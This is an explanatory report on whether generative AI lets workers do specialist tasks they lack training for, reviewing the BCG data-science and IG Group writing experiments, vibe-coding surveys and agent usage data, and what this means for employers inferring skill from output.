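# Whether AI lets workers do tasks they could not otherwise do, and what this does to employers' judgement of skill

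## Doing a task, having the skill, and showing it to an employer

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material from instructions in ordinary language. Many workers use it to speed up work they already know how to do. Some also use it to finish work for which they have no training. For example, a marketing manager might hand in a working computer program, or a management consultant might build a statistical model. This makes it harder for employers to judge workers' skills from their work, since a good program used to be fair evidence that the person who handed it in knew how to write one.

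Labour economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. The distinction begins to matter when technology changes who or what does each task, so that people with a given skill no longer always do the same ones. In Autor's example, airport check-in machines took over seat assignment and boarding passes from gate agents, while computers helped the same agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets.

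A person can perform more tasks with a chatbot than without one, so "skill" needs a narrower meaning here. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues separate the capability to complete a task from the deeper knowledge that lets someone complete it without technological aids. Below, "skill" means what a person can do and explain without AI, and "skill with AI" means the ability to get good work out of an AI system.

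Most early research on AI at work concerned tasks that the participants could already do. Researchers typically gave an AI system to some workers and not to others, then compared the speed and quality of their work. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research and found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, used realistic consulting tasks, but these too were within the participants' line of work.

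Whether AI lets people do tasks they could not do at all is a different question, and it does not fit neatly into any one of economists' usual categories. Restrepo (2025) lists four things a new technology can do: make workers more productive, for instance in tasks they already perform; make machines more productive; shift workers' tasks to machines; or create new tasks. When AI helps a worker take on a task that belonged to another occupation, a person still does the task, but a machine may supply the skill.

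### Four scores

To test whether AI lets workers do a task they could not otherwise do, a study needs scores on that task for the worker alone, the AI alone, the worker with AI, and people who do the task for a living. Without the last score, the specialist benchmark, a study could count workers as successful because they improved with AI, even if they still did the task poorly.

In an invented example, a firm wants an analysis of its sales records, marks each attempt out of 100, and can use anything above 70. A specialist scores 85. An outsider with no training in data analysis scores 25 alone, and the AI scores 40 when given only the request. Together, the outsider and the AI score 75, so the firm can use their analysis. This is capability expansion, in which a worker completes a task with AI that neither could complete alone.

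If the AI alone had scored 75, the outsider would still have gone from 25 to 75 but would have added nothing, because the firm could have typed in the request itself.

| Invented case | Outsider alone | AI alone | Outsider with AI | Specialist | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | 75 | 85 | Capability has expanded |
| B | 25 | 75 | 75 | 85 | The outsider adds nothing |
| C | 25 | 75 | 60 | 85 | The outsider spoils the AI's work |

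Case C happens in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The same experimenters used the same set-up for classifying pictures of birds, where people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

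Researchers cannot tell case A from case B unless they also measure how the AI scores alone, and most experiments leave this out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, of which only 171 also measured the AI alone. People with AI outscored people without it by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). In those 171, people with AI scored about a third of a standard deviation below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. A gain from using AI is therefore not always a gain from partnership. These results do not rule out capability expansion, because an average over many tasks can hide the ones where both partners were necessary, and the 2024 analysis left out tasks that one partner could not do alone.

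*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyses data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with Llama raised them by an estimated 16, even though Llama alone did worse than people alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which copying its answers cannot explain. Conversation with the AI seems to be part of the reason. In a second dataset, people who received the AI's advice but could not reply to it did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

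Even fewer studies include specialists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with experts and with AI models working alone, and the ranking varied by test. On HPCT, novices with AI scored 0.413, above the experts (0.310) but about the same as the average model alone (0.411). On MBCT, they scored 0.253, below both the experts (0.325) and the AI alone (0.492). They clearly beat the best model alone only on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, by 0.278 to 0.211.

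Wiles and colleagues came closest to the full comparison. They gave data science tasks to consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without, and used 44 of the firm's data scientists as the benchmark. On a coding task, consultants without AI fell 63 percentage points short of the data scientists, and those with it fell 14 points short. The designers built the tasks so that ChatGPT's own answer would be wrong, which makes this a case of type A. However, it remains unclear how far the AI would have got unaided, because it was judged only on its final answer, while the participants were scored on the percentage of steps they got right.

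The AI's own score also goes out of date quickly. Wiles and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2024. By June 2026, leading systems could complete software tasks that would take a person hours and could get past obstacles without human help, according to *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI may now score 75 on a task where it scored 40 in 2024, which turns case A into case B. In a mid-2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks by itself within a year (Anthropic, 2026).

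### Augmentation and substitution of skill

AI augments a skill when it improves what a person can produce with that skill, so the skill still matters to the result. It substitutes for a skill when it supplies the skill, so people who have the skill and people who lack it produce similar results. Telling these apart requires comparing results with and without AI, both for someone who has the skill and for someone who lacks it.

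At the invented firm, the specialist scored 60 points more than the outsider when neither used AI. Suppose the specialist scores 87 with AI. The outsider scored 75 with AI, so the gap shrinks to 12 points, and AI has made up for most of the advantage that training gave the specialist on this task. On a harder analysis, the same AI might raise the specialist's score from 60 to 90 and the outsider's from 5 to 15. The gap would then grow from 55 points to 75, and training would give the specialist a larger advantage than before.

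*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) puts the relation into a formula. Rank problems by difficulty from 0 to 1, and let a worker with knowledge x solve everything up to x. With AI, the same worker can solve problems up to

x + r(1 − x),

where r, a number between 0 and 1, stands for how much the AI can help. With r at 0.5, a worker at 0.2 rises to 0.6 and a worker at 0.8 rises to 0.9. The weaker worker gains four times as much. The gap between them falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and in general it shrinks to (1 − r) times its old size. So long as r is below 1, some of the advantage of knowing more survives; as r approaches 1, the AI substitutes for the skill altogether. This is an assumption about how AI helps, not a finding, and it cannot produce the harder analysis above, in which the gap widened.

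An AI tool can substitute for one skill and augment another in the same piece of work. Anthropic's study of coding covered about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, and counted a success as verified if there was evidence for it, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29% of the time, so a background in programming made little difference. Understanding the task made a bigger difference. Across all sessions, novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation must follow counts as an expert on this measure. One weakness of the evidence is that an AI model judged both the user's expertise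 and the outcome from the same transcript, so users may look more expert when their sessions go well.

Riedl and Weidmann reach a similar result using a different method. AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak solo performers by roughly 59%, so it partly substituted for solo ability. But people also differed in how well they worked with the AI, and this depended only partly on their solo ability. Some of the best solo performers ranked lower once everyone had AI help. Working well with AI is therefore a skill in its own right, and a test of either ability is an imperfect measure of the other.

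The word "augmentation" has other meanings in this literature. Vaccaro and colleagues use it to mean only that people with AI do better than people without it, which is true in all three invented cases. They use "synergy" when people with AI do better than both people alone and AI alone. Anthropic (2026) uses "augmentation" for a collaborative style of working with its models, regardless of how that affects the result.

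### Three meanings of "could not otherwise do"

When a worker says that a piece of work would not exist without AI, they may mean one of three things. They may lack the skill to do it, however much time they had. They may be able to do it, or to learn how, but not in the time available. Or they may have been able to do it themselves but would not have thought the result worth the hours.

Surveys often conflate these meanings. Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their work and reported that 27% of what they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. The question in its *Claude at Work Survey* was what share of the work "wouldn't have happened otherwise", meaning that nobody would have done it. People's examples included nice-to-have dashboards and exploratory work that was not worth doing by hand. Much of this is work they would not have bothered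 to do, so the figure is a poor measure of new abilities. One engineer, describing a complex user interface built with Claude, combined two of the meanings: "I would not have been able to do it, definitely not on time."

Estimates also depend on whether one counts workers or conversations. *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are*, by Mealha, reports a survey by Use.AI, which sells access to AI models. In it, 64% of workers said they had used AI for work they could not have done independently. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic used its model to assess whether users could have done their tasks alone, based on about a million conversations. The model judged that they could in 88% of all conversations and 82% of those about software development. Both results can be right, because the survey counts people who have ever used AI this way, while the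 index counts conversations, many of them personal and trivial. The index also relies on a model's guesses about users' abilities from their conversations.

Experiments give clearer evidence, but they also measure something narrower than whether a worker can do a task. The consultants in the study by Wiles and colleagues had 90 minutes for each task, and nobody without AI produced a perfect answer to the coding task. Some of them probably would have with two weeks and a good textbook. The experiment shows that they could not do so by the deadline, which is what matters to many employers, but it is weaker evidence of what they are capable of.

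### Why employers infer skill from output

Employers cannot see skill directly and have to estimate it, because most decisions about staff depend on how well someone will do future work. A hiring manager has to guess how an applicant will handle tasks they have never done for the firm. A promotion gives someone different tasks from the ones that earned it. Pay depends partly on how hard the person would be to replace. Some work cannot be checked before mistakes in it do harm, or would take as long to check as to do, so the employer must trust whoever does it.

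Employers usually judge skill from output, such as a report, a piece of code or a cover letter. Economists call such evidence a signal, meaning something an employer can see and uses to infer what it can't. Output was a fairly good signal as long as people who lacked a skill could rarely produce work that required it. When workers use AI, their output shows the employer how well they do with AI, but the employer's decision may depend on how well they do alone.

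If the AI will always be available and the next task will resemble the last, the employer is paying for what the worker can do with AI, and can judge that by results. The worker's own skill matters when someone has to notice that the AI is wrong. BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, recommends AI as a way for staff to do more than either they or the AI could do alone, but warns that they may not know enough to check the work. In the invented firm, the outsider's 75 would look the same as that of a middling analyst who used no AI. If the March figures contained a duplicated file, the analyst would have a fair chance of spotting it, while the outsider might have to rely on the same AI that had missed it.

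## How people without the training complete specialist work with AI

Many management consultants can tidy a table of sales figures in Excel but could not write a program to do it. In March and April 2024, Wiles and colleagues gave data science tasks to consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). More than 60% of these consultants had never written code or knew only the basics.

### The experiment at Boston Consulting Group

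The researchers invited all of BCG's consultants to take part and randomly split 986 volunteers into two equal groups, balanced on factors such as coding skill, education and experience with ChatGPT. One group spent 15 to 20 minutes learning to get technical help from ChatGPT (running GPT-4), then used it on the tasks. The other group trained for the same time with Google and programming help sites such as Stack Overflow, and worked without AI. Each person attempted two of three tasks, drawn at random, with up to 90 minutes for each. The main analysis covers the 487 people who submitted work for both. To set the benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

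In the coding task, participants received two messy files about customers, orders and products. They had to write Python code that cleaned and joined the files and found the top five customers in a given period. The instructions explained how to treat missing, junk and duplicate entries, because the researchers wanted to test whether people could write working code, not whether they knew how to clean data.

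In the statistics task, participants had to interpret charts, work out probabilities and find the mistakes in analyses like those an AI might produce. In the prediction task, they used records of international football matches to build a model of how predictable each match was. Data scientists at BCG and researchers at OpenAI designed all three tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if a participant simply gave it the question.

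The table shows how far each group was from the data scientists' average. Coding and statistics differences are in percentage points. For prediction, 0 means the answer matches one of the data scientists' answers, and −1 means it is unrelated to any of them.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | With AI, already competent at coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | −5 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | −5 |
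| Prediction | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.20 |

AI helped on all three tasks, most of all on coding. Consultants with AI finished the coding task about 9 minutes sooner than those without it, and the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner. According to BCG's own account of the experiment, even consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' score on the coding task with AI. One of them said, "I feel that I've become a coder now", but admitted to not knowing how to code.

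The coding results from Wiles and colleagues are too uncertain to show that consultants with AI did as well as data scientists. The researchers conclude that they did because the 14-point difference was not statistically significant. But the comparison included so few data scientists that the consultants' shortfall could plausibly be about 30 points.

The scores also include credit for unfinished work. Of the 167 people who submitted the coding task with AI, only five named all five customers correctly, and none of the 133 without AI did. The researchers had announced in advance that they would mark this task on the final answer, but because so few people got it right, they switched to the share of correct steps, weighted by difficulty. This reasonably measures how far people got in 90 minutes, but 97% of the consultants with AI would have given a manager the wrong list of customers.

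ChatGPT also failed on the final answer when it worked alone. Judged by final answers, the coding task produced at most five cases in which AI expanded what a person could do. The partial scores are more encouraging, but there is no matching score for the AI.

AI helped consultants most on the stages of the coding task where they were furthest behind the data scientists. Without it, they scored 26 points lower than the data scientists on the first stage (reading and cleaning the data), 64 points lower on correcting bad entries, and 82 points lower on joining and filtering the files. BCG reports that many consultants without AI got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first few fields. AI raised the three scores by about 20, 44 and 74 points. Much of this gain came from getting people past the point where they would have been stuck. The largest remaining gap, about 20 points,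 was in correcting bad entries, where a program can run without errors and still leave the wrong rows in place.

### Who gained most

On coding and statistics, AI most helped the people with the least coding experience, as one would expect if it substituted for some of the skill they lacked. In statistics, it raised scores by 31 points for people who had never coded and by about 16 for competent coders. People who could already code still came closest to the data scientists, even in statistics, which required no coding.

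On the prediction task, by contrast, AI improved competent coders' scores by about 0.27 and those of people who had never coded by about 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The difference between these gains could be due to chance. If it is real, AI augmented the coders' skill on this task.

BCG's explanation is that learning to code teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check and correct separately. That habit would matter most in the prediction task, which had no set method and many acceptable answers. But the researchers did not assign coding experience at random, so competent coders may simply have been better at quantitative work in general.

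Knowing the AI's limits also seems to have helped on the prediction task. Before the experiment, participants guessed which of several questions GPT-4 could answer. AI improved the better guessers' prediction scores by about 0.32 and everyone else's by about 0.13. The better guessers had no clear advantage on the coding and statistics tasks.

### What the person and the AI each contribute

The coding task shows how someone can produce a Python program without knowing Python. A typical attempt might go as follows.

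First, the person splits the problem. To find the five customers requested in the brief, they must load two files, separate columns that hold more than one fact, remove bad entries, join the files and rank the result. The AI can suggest these steps, but it may misread the purpose of the work. BCG found that in the prediction task, ChatGPT was likely to mistake the goal if a participant pasted in the whole question without dividing it up or explaining it. Some participants did worse on that task with AI than they would have without it.

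Next, the person asks the AI for code for one part and gives it any facts it needs, such as column names. The AI works out which commands to use, in what order and with what punctuation. The person then copies the code into a programming environment and runs it. In this experiment, the environment was Google's Colab, which the researchers had shown everyone how to set up.

If the program stops with an error message, the person can paste the message into the chat and ask for a correction without understanding it. But nothing prompts the person to ask if the program runs and gives a wrong answer. For example, if one customer appears twice in the customer file, joining the files might count all of that customer's orders twice and push the customer into the top five. Someone who has seen duplicates in Excel might wonder why the total is so high.

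Finally, the person describes what is wrong and asks again. "The totals for this customer are double what they should be" gives the AI much more information than "this is wrong".

The consultants were well prepared for all of this except the programming. Most had already learned the basics of data cleaning through tools that require no code, and BCG stresses that they knew what a correct result should look like. The researchers had also written down the cleaning rules for them. The experiment is good evidence that AI can supply missing programming skill to people who understand the work, but weaker evidence about people who understand neither the programming nor the work.

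### Testing the consultants without AI

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without AI. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others. About a third of each group correctly answered a question about selecting rows of data in Python, although many of those who had used AI had just submitted Python code that did something similar. In an article for Fortune (2024), the researchers wrote that the participants were "not genuinely 'reskilled'". They called AI an exoskeleton, after the wearable frames that let people lift more while they wear them.

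The test was not very sensitive, however. On the other four questions, between 73% and 91% of the consultants without AI gave the right answer, which left little room for the AI group to do better. Both groups had also spent the session practising data science, so similar scores could mean that neither group learned anything or that both learned equally. More usefully, BCG reports that people who had done the coding task scored the same as people who had not, so people seem to have learned little by doing it. But they had spent at most 90 minutes on it and did not know a test was coming, so the result is weak evidence of what people learn over months of work with AI.

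Using ChatGPT also made consultants overestimate its abilities more. After the tasks, the researchers asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven unrelated problems, four of which it almost always got wrong. One was choosing the best move in noughts and crosses. Both groups greatly overestimated its chances on these four, but consultants who had used ChatGPT rated its chances on each 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who had not.

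This did no obvious harm during the experiment, since people who began with too much faith in GPT-4 gained nearly as much from it on the coding task as everyone else. It could do more harm outside an experiment, because a consultant who has just finished an unfamiliar task with AI has a reason to attempt a harder one, and may be slower to see that the AI can't do it.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

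Only about half of the 986 volunteers completed both tasks, and most of those who dropped out never started. This would bias the comparison if different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups, but the comparison looks sound. The researchers found no significant difference in the numbers who left. When they recalculated the effect of AI on the coding score under the most and least favourable assumptions about who was missing, it stayed between 47 and 56 points.

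It is less clear how far the results apply to other workers. More than 70% of the participants had a master's degree or doctorate, and over a quarter already wrote some code at work. They had also volunteered for a study of AI. An office worker with less education and no interest in AI might gain less.

The tasks were also much smaller than a data scientist's job. Each had a written brief and took no more than 90 minutes. In a real project, someone has to decide which question to ask, find out whether the data can answer it, persuade a client to accept the result and fix the program if it breaks later. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a complete project or advanced methods. They conclude that the work of consultants with AI is not interchangeable with that of data scientists, despite the similar scores.

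The benchmark is limited because the data scientists worked without AI. If AI would have raised their scores too, the consultants were further behind than the table shows. A firm choosing between a consultant and a data scientist would presumably give AI to both.

There are also problems with who ran the study and how they marked it. Six of the eight authors were current or former BCG employees, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment. BCG advises companies on AI, and OpenAI sells the product under test. Still, the researchers published their plan in advance and reported results unwelcome to both companies, such as the lack of learning.

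They also used another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, to mark the parts of the tasks that had no simple right answer. The model might favour answers that sound like its own, which would inflate the scores of the group with ChatGPT. A data scientist checked the automatic marking. Such bias cannot explain the result on the prediction task, which was scored by numerical distance from the data scientists' answers, and it could not easily explain a gap as large as the one in coding.

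### When an AI agent does more of the work

In 2024 the consultants copied code, results and error messages between ChatGPT and the program. An AI agent can open files, write code, run it, read the error message and try again by itself, often many times before the user looks at the result. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, the agent took an average of about ten actions per instruction from the user. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

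People are also giving agents larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This estimate is based on what people requested, not what Codex completed. Johnston and several co-authors work for OpenAI.

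Codex use grew faster among people who are not software developers than among developers, but few of the newcomers seem to use it mainly to program. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) puts knowledge workers at about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users, and lists reports and spreadsheets among the main things they make. Codex's growth is therefore weak evidence that untrained people are building software.

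*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows an education professional with no background in software who built an app for managing school trips. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI and judging the result by how it runs, without reading the code. She wrote a specification, had Google's AI build the app, tested it and had the bugs corrected. The AI made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed. She was not quite a beginner with AI, because she had completed an online course in which she made more than 20 smaller things with it. A single success also cannot show how many people try this and fail.

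Surveys suggest that other people without formal training also build software with AI. Gillespie (2026), in *34% of people shipping software using AI tools*, reports a survey for Zapier, which sells software for automating work. About a third of the respondents had no formal programming background. However, all 818 respondents had already built or deployed a working tool with AI, according to a description of the survey republished by KRDO, an American broadcaster. The survey therefore covers only people who had succeeded, and can't show what share of untrained workers could do the same.

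Professional programmers also use AI to go beyond their training. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of developers, 36.9% of responses described work that was possible only with AI. These split into 24.2% where the person had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity for the work, and 12.7% where it had been too much effort. One developer had been "fully dependent on others" for data analysis. Another, who used to work only on the part of a system that users do not see, could now work on all of it. These people were moving into a neighbouring field and already had a good idea of what software should do and how it tends to fail.

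### Building a program without being able to read it

People who cannot program have more trouble checking and repairing software made with AI than getting a first version. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, with equal numbers of professionals, novices and people with no training or professional experience in programming. The untrained group agreed most strongly that AI let them build software they could not have built otherwise. They were also more likely than professionals to let the AI write everything with little intervention, to ask it again when something went wrong instead of looking for the fault, and to give up because they could not understand the code.

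All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and knew that it could look right and still be wrong, but they differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked it were in the untrained group. Fawzy and colleagues call vibe coding "partially democratising" because it spreads the ability to make software further than the ability to evaluate it. Only 28% of the untrained group used vibe coding for work, so many of their unchecked programs were probably hobby projects in which a mistake would do little harm.

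These habits are self-reported, and the categories are rough. When the researchers asked some participants about their experience again four weeks later, a quarter put themselves in a different group. Time spent coding without AI was a better predictor of how often people checked the code than their group was. This suggests that practice matters more than formal status, though people who enjoy checking code may also practise more.

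People who use agents still need to check the results. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with ordinary chatbots at programming statistical analyses. The agents eliminated almost all failures in which the program would not run or left out some of the results, but only about half of those in which it ran and gave a wrong value. An untrained user therefore sees far fewer error messages, but would find many of the remaining mistakes only by checking carefully.

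Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested how much the results of AI coding depend on the person using it. They asked 100 university students to build or extend three small apps by giving instructions to an AI, and hid the code so the students couldn't edit it. The average score was 0.45 out of 1, and the best was 0.83. The researchers had built the reference versions of the apps with the same tool, so the AI could have produced everything the students needed if they had given it the right instructions and caught its mistakes in time.

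Students who knew more computer science did better (a correlation of 0.39), as did better writers (0.29). After the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the link with computer science remained, but the link with writing became too weak to be sure of. Students who used AI more often in daily life scored slightly worse. All the students had some training, from an introductory computer science course, and people without it might have scored lower still.

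This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that people outside software succeed nearly as often as programmers when they produce code with Claude. But the students all had the same tasks, while Claude's users choose their own. A lawyer who wants a script to find missing clauses in contracts has a simpler task than a software engineer rebuilding a payment system, and knows exactly what the script should find. The students also had no code to read, which removed one advantage of knowing how to program.

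In Anthropic's data, the difference is larger among sessions that ran into trouble. People who seemed new to the task reached verified success in 4% of these sessions, compared with 15% for experts. The newcomers gave up without any code in 19% of them, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. The true difference may be larger, because experts tended to run into trouble on harder problems.

### More programs, but not more use

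If AI has made it possible for many more people to build software, more software should appear, and it has.

Apple's App Store gained 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower that Tilley reports in *The Vibe Coding Effect*. Tilley considers AI coding tools the likely cause. The count does not show who made the apps, and experienced developers working faster could account for much of the rise.

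In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. They estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other in producing software, so making code easier to produce helps only until the work that people still do becomes the bottleneck.

Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, similarly found that AI coding tools led to more and faster first-time product launches among new businesses. But the number of economically viable newcomers rose only for products where AI helped with development without automating all of it. One possible reason is that a product anyone can make with AI soon has many competitors.

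### Capability expansion or substitution

Anthropic's comparison of occupations and the school-trips app both suggest that AI now substitutes for much of the skill of programming when programs are small and their results are easy to check. But *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) concluded that people outside the profession would probably struggle to build large and complex systems by prompting alone. Agents have improved since then, but the evidence of untrained people succeeding still comes mostly from small tools and apps.

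Whether this is also capability expansion depends on what the agent would have produced without the person's help. If a one-line request for a school-trips app would have given the school something just as useful, the app's maker added only the idea. It was capability expansion if the app worked because she knew how the school organises its trips, wrote that down and noticed when the app got it wrong. This second explanation fits her case better. It also fits the students' results, since the same AI produced good apps for some of them and poor ones for others. Surveys and usage records don't show how the agent would have done alone, so they cannot settle the question for most users.

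The BCG coding task would probably have a different result today. It came with two files and written cleaning rules, and it had a single correct answer, so an agent can now be expected to finish it from the instructions alone. A consultant would still be useful if nobody had written the cleaning rules, because someone would have to tell the agent which entries the firm regards as junk.

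## Where the help stops

The BCG consultants could not program, but they knew what a clean customer list should look like. In a 2024 experiment at IG Group, a British financial trading company, some participants knew less about the specialist work they attempted. Researchers asked marketing staff, software developers and data scientists to write web articles, a job normally done by the company's specialist writers. With AI, the marketing staff wrote about as well as those writers, but the developers and data scientists did not.

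*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to "knowledge distance", the distance between a worker's field and the task's. The "GenAI wall" is the point at which AI can no longer do much to narrow the gap between outsiders and specialists.

### The experiment at IG Group

The 78 participants were 12 web analysts, who regularly write articles for the site; 26 marketing specialists, who do related work but don't write articles; and 40 technology specialists. Each person planned an article on investing, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some of them IG's own generative AI tools. Executives at the company marked the results from 1 to 5, according to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

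| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

In planning, AI substituted for the skill and removed almost the whole gap. Both groups of outsiders started about 0.8 points behind the web analysts, but with AI they did better than web analysts who worked without it.

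The technology specialists scored about half a point lower in writing than the other two groups, and AI made almost no difference to their scores, which averaged 3.38 in one condition and 3.42 in the other. Harvard Business Review reports the higher average for those without AI, while Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, reports it for those with AI.

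AI's effect on the marketing specialists' writing is harder to judge, because Harvard Business Review gives unaided writing marks only for the technology specialists. It says the web analysts wrote best when nobody had AI, but the marketing specialists may already have been fairly good writers. Olga Pirog, who ran data and AI at IG, told the magazine that AI gave them the hands-on skill they lacked.

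AI also cut average planning time from about 63 minutes to 23, and average writing time from 87 minutes to 22. These figures combine all three groups. If the technology specialists saved as much time as everyone else, AI let them write an equally good article in a quarter of the time.

### Why the technology specialists fell short

After interviewing the participants, the researchers concluded that the technology specialists could not tell which of the AI's suggestions to keep. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by one of the researchers, Bojinov, reports that the specialists treated their articles like technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They took out marketing language, cut articles below the length that works best for search engines, and deleted lines urging readers to act. One data scientist said of the AI's catchy openings, "I didn't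 fully understand what it was doing", and admitted adding "random stuff" to sound more like marketing.

The marketing specialists had not written such articles either, but they knew what a good one looked like, so they could improve the AI's draft. Planning required less of this judgement, because a plan follows a template and most people can see whether a heading suits the topic. Writing involves many small choices about tone and emphasis that nobody has written down as rules.

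Other accounts of the experiment describe different behaviour. According to Harvard Business Review, many technology specialists simply copied and pasted the AI's text. Bojinov told Charter, a publication about the workplace, that people using AI in a field they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model".

People who paste in the AI's text should score the same as the AI, while people who make harmful edits should score lower. If the AI's unedited articles would have earned 3.9, IG could have solved the problem by telling its developers to leave the text alone. If they would have earned 3.4, the articles needed someone who understood marketing. Marking a few unedited articles would have shown which account is right, but neither Harvard Business Review nor Candelon and Bojinov give any such marks.

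### How far to trust the idea of knowledge distance

The groups were very small. If the researchers split the 12 web analysts evenly, only about six wrote with AI, so their average mark could easily be off by a few tenths of a point. The near tie between web analysts and marketing specialists is therefore poor evidence that they were equally good. The gap between marketing and technology specialists is more reliable, since it compares roughly 13 people with 20.

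Besides knowing less about marketing, developers may dislike marketing prose or make less effort on a task they will never have to do again. One participant cut much of the AI's text because he preferred articles that are "clear and direct". He may have recognised the marketing language and thought the article better without it. The marks reflect what IG's executives wanted, and some readers might have preferred his version.

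A stronger test would also send people in the other direction, for instance by asking marketing staff to write software. The BCG experiment comes close to this, because consultants who mostly could not program scored near the data scientists on a coding task when they used AI. The results of both experiments make more sense if distance means being unable to recognise good work, rather than being unable to produce it. The consultants were fairly close in that sense, as were IG's marketing specialists. If distance meant being unable to produce the work, the consultants would have been far away, and AI should have helped them less.

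In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), some researchers who used AI outside their main field reported the opposite pattern, finding it most helpful in the subjects they knew least. An operations researcher learned little from it about her own field but said it was "educating" her about labour economics. However, she was describing how much she learned, not the quality of her work. People who know little about a subject can learn the most from AI but are also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

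### When specialists follow the AI into a mistake

Knowing the field does not always protect people from the AI's mistakes. The 758 BCG consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* were doing their own kind of work. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly, and it is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, which is now several generations old.

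About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe, which the researchers had checked beforehand were of a kind GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks than those without, worked 25% faster and scored about 5.8 out of 10 for quality, compared with 4.4. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants in the lower half on a preliminary task without AI improved by 31%, while those in the upper half improved by 11%.

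The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed those details.

Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4. In a third group, which had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well, 60% did. The instructions may have made people rely on the AI more, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

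The result comes from a single task, which the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong. It therefore shows how people behave when the AI is wrong, not how often that happens. It is still striking, because the consultants could have ignored the AI and done as well as colleagues who worked without it.

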